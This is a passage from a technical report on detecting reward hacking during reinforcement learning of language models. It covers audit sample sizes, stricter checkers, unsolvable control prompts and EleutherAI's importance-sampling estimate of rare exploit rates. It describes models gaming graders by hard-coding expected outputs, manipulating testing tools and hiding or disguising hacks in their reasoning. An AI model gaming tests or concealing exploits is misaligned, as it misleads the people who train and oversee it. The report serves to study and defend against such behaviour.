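This calculation requires independent draws. Answers to the same prompt are often alike, since an exploit that works once will usually work again. If an audit covers 64 answers in eight complete groups of eight, and the model either always or never cheats on a given prompt, the audit has checked only eight prompts. Eight clean prompts rule out only an exploit share above 31%. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, N answers give as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.75, similar to the one that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found for correctness, the 64 answers would be equivalent to about ten independent ones.

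The remedy is to draw one answer from each of 59 randomly chosen prompts. Yang found a similar advantage in using more prompts when comparing models. With 512,000 answers per model, 4,000 prompts with 128 answers each gave an 88% chance of detecting a real loss, while 1,000 prompts with 512 answers each gave only a 49% chance.

The stricter checker can miss exploits and may also reject honest work. If it catches 80% of exploits, 59 answers that all pass it rule out an exploit share above about 6%, rather than the 5% for a perfect checker. Because it may reject honest work, a failure needs an explanation before anyone calls it cheating. Hu and colleagues confirmed a hack only if the answer passed the original checker, failed the strict one and contained one of three known tricks. Their strict checker avoids the testing tool that the tricks manipulate by running the solution in an isolated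 process, calling the function directly and comparing its output with the expected text. They read 400 answers that met all three conditions, and every one was a hack.

That check shows the positive labels were reliable, but it doesn't measure how many hacks the rule missed. The strict grader used the same test inputs as the original, so a program that hard-coded the expected outputs passed both. For the Qwen models trained without a description of the tricks, such programs accounted for most of the strict passes. An audit therefore needs new test inputs as well as a safer way to run the old ones.

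Auditors also need to read the submitted answer, not just the model's reasoning. In the same experiments, about 30% of confirmed hacks were hidden or disguised in the reasoning for the two Qwen models, and nearly all were for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

Prompts known to be unsolvable, like those in ImpossibleBench, provide a control because any pass on them is an exploit or a grading error, which the team can detect without a stricter checker. These prompts belong in a separate evaluation at each checkpoint rather than in training, where GRPO would reinforce any exploit that passed. They reveal only exploits that work on that kind of task, so zero passes on them doesn't rule out exploits on the training prompts. The team can also test the checker itself with planted exploits, which it should reject, and known correct solutions, which it should accept.

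The peak near zero needs a different check, for correct answers that the grader rejected. Yang checked 4,224 answers to 33 problems that the starting model had sometimes solved and the trained model never did, and found no correct answers that the grader had rejected. A single wrong answer made up more than half of the answers to these problems, compared with 32% on similar problems that the trained model still sometimes solved. When one answer dominates like this, the reference answer may be wrong, so it's worth checking before concluding that the model made a mistake.

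A third sample should come from mixed groups, because an audit of perfect groups alone can miss most of the bad grading, as it would have in Zhang's experiments.

### Exploits too rare to appear in a group

None of these audits can find an exploit that the model hasn't yet produced. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer, a sample of 10,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of containing it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to estimate such probabilities with importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is more common and then corrects for the difference.

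The method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. This copy, the donor, then answers the same problems with reasoning, and the original model continues from the first few words of that reasoning. For each problem, the estimated exploit probability is the average over attempts of

(1 if the answer exploits the grader, otherwise 0) × (probability of the opening under the original model) / (its probability under the donor)

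For example, if 4% of the continued answers are exploits and every opening is 100,000 times less likely under the original model than under the donor, the estimate is 0.04/100,000, or 4 in 10 million.

EleutherAI tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it learned to cheat from examples. The programming problems had deliberately weak verifiers and included hints about how to exploit them. For comparison, the researchers measured the exploit rate directly, with 64 answers per problem at the early checkpoints.

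| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of between about 60 and 100,000. The correction can also be so noisy that it gives an impossible probability, such as the estimate of 1.1 at checkpoint 100. The early estimates were too low because the method missed the most common route to an exploit. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful exploits came with reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". These exploits looked like accidents, whereas the donor's openings led towards deliberate cheating. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that a run is safe.

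The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the model would later use an exploit in more than 10% of its answers. The AUC, which is the chance that a case where the exploit took hold ranks above one where it didn't, was 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. When another language model wrote the openings, the AUCs were only 0.27 and 0.52.

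There were only 16 cases, though, and eight of the ten negatives came from control training on unrelated data. The task was mostly to tell whether a model was learning to cheat from examples. All the training was supervised, so the result doesn't show that the slope would work during reinforcement learning, where honest and exploitative answers develop in the same run. The donor also needs examples of exploits, so the method may miss exploits of kinds that nobody has thought of.

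### False alarms

To interpret an alarm, a team needs to know how often it goes off in healthy runs. None of the monitoring guides discussed earlier reports a measured false-alarm rate for an alarm based on the shape of the reward distribution. EleutherAI's AUC describes a ranking of 16 cases and doesn't set a threshold for raising an alarm, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

A team could measure its own alarm's false-alarm rate by replaying the alarm on past runs whose answers have passed an audit. The sample sizes in the audit table apply here too, with runs in place of answers. Ten healthy runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to 26% per run, and it would take 59 such runs to bring that upper limit below 5%. Thousands of steps from a single run don't help much, because neighbouring steps share nearly the same model and often the same faults. Simulating counts from the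 fitted Beta-binomial takes little compute and can identify alarms that would go off by chance alone, but it can't show how an alarm responds to new skills, grader updates or other ordinary events in a real run.
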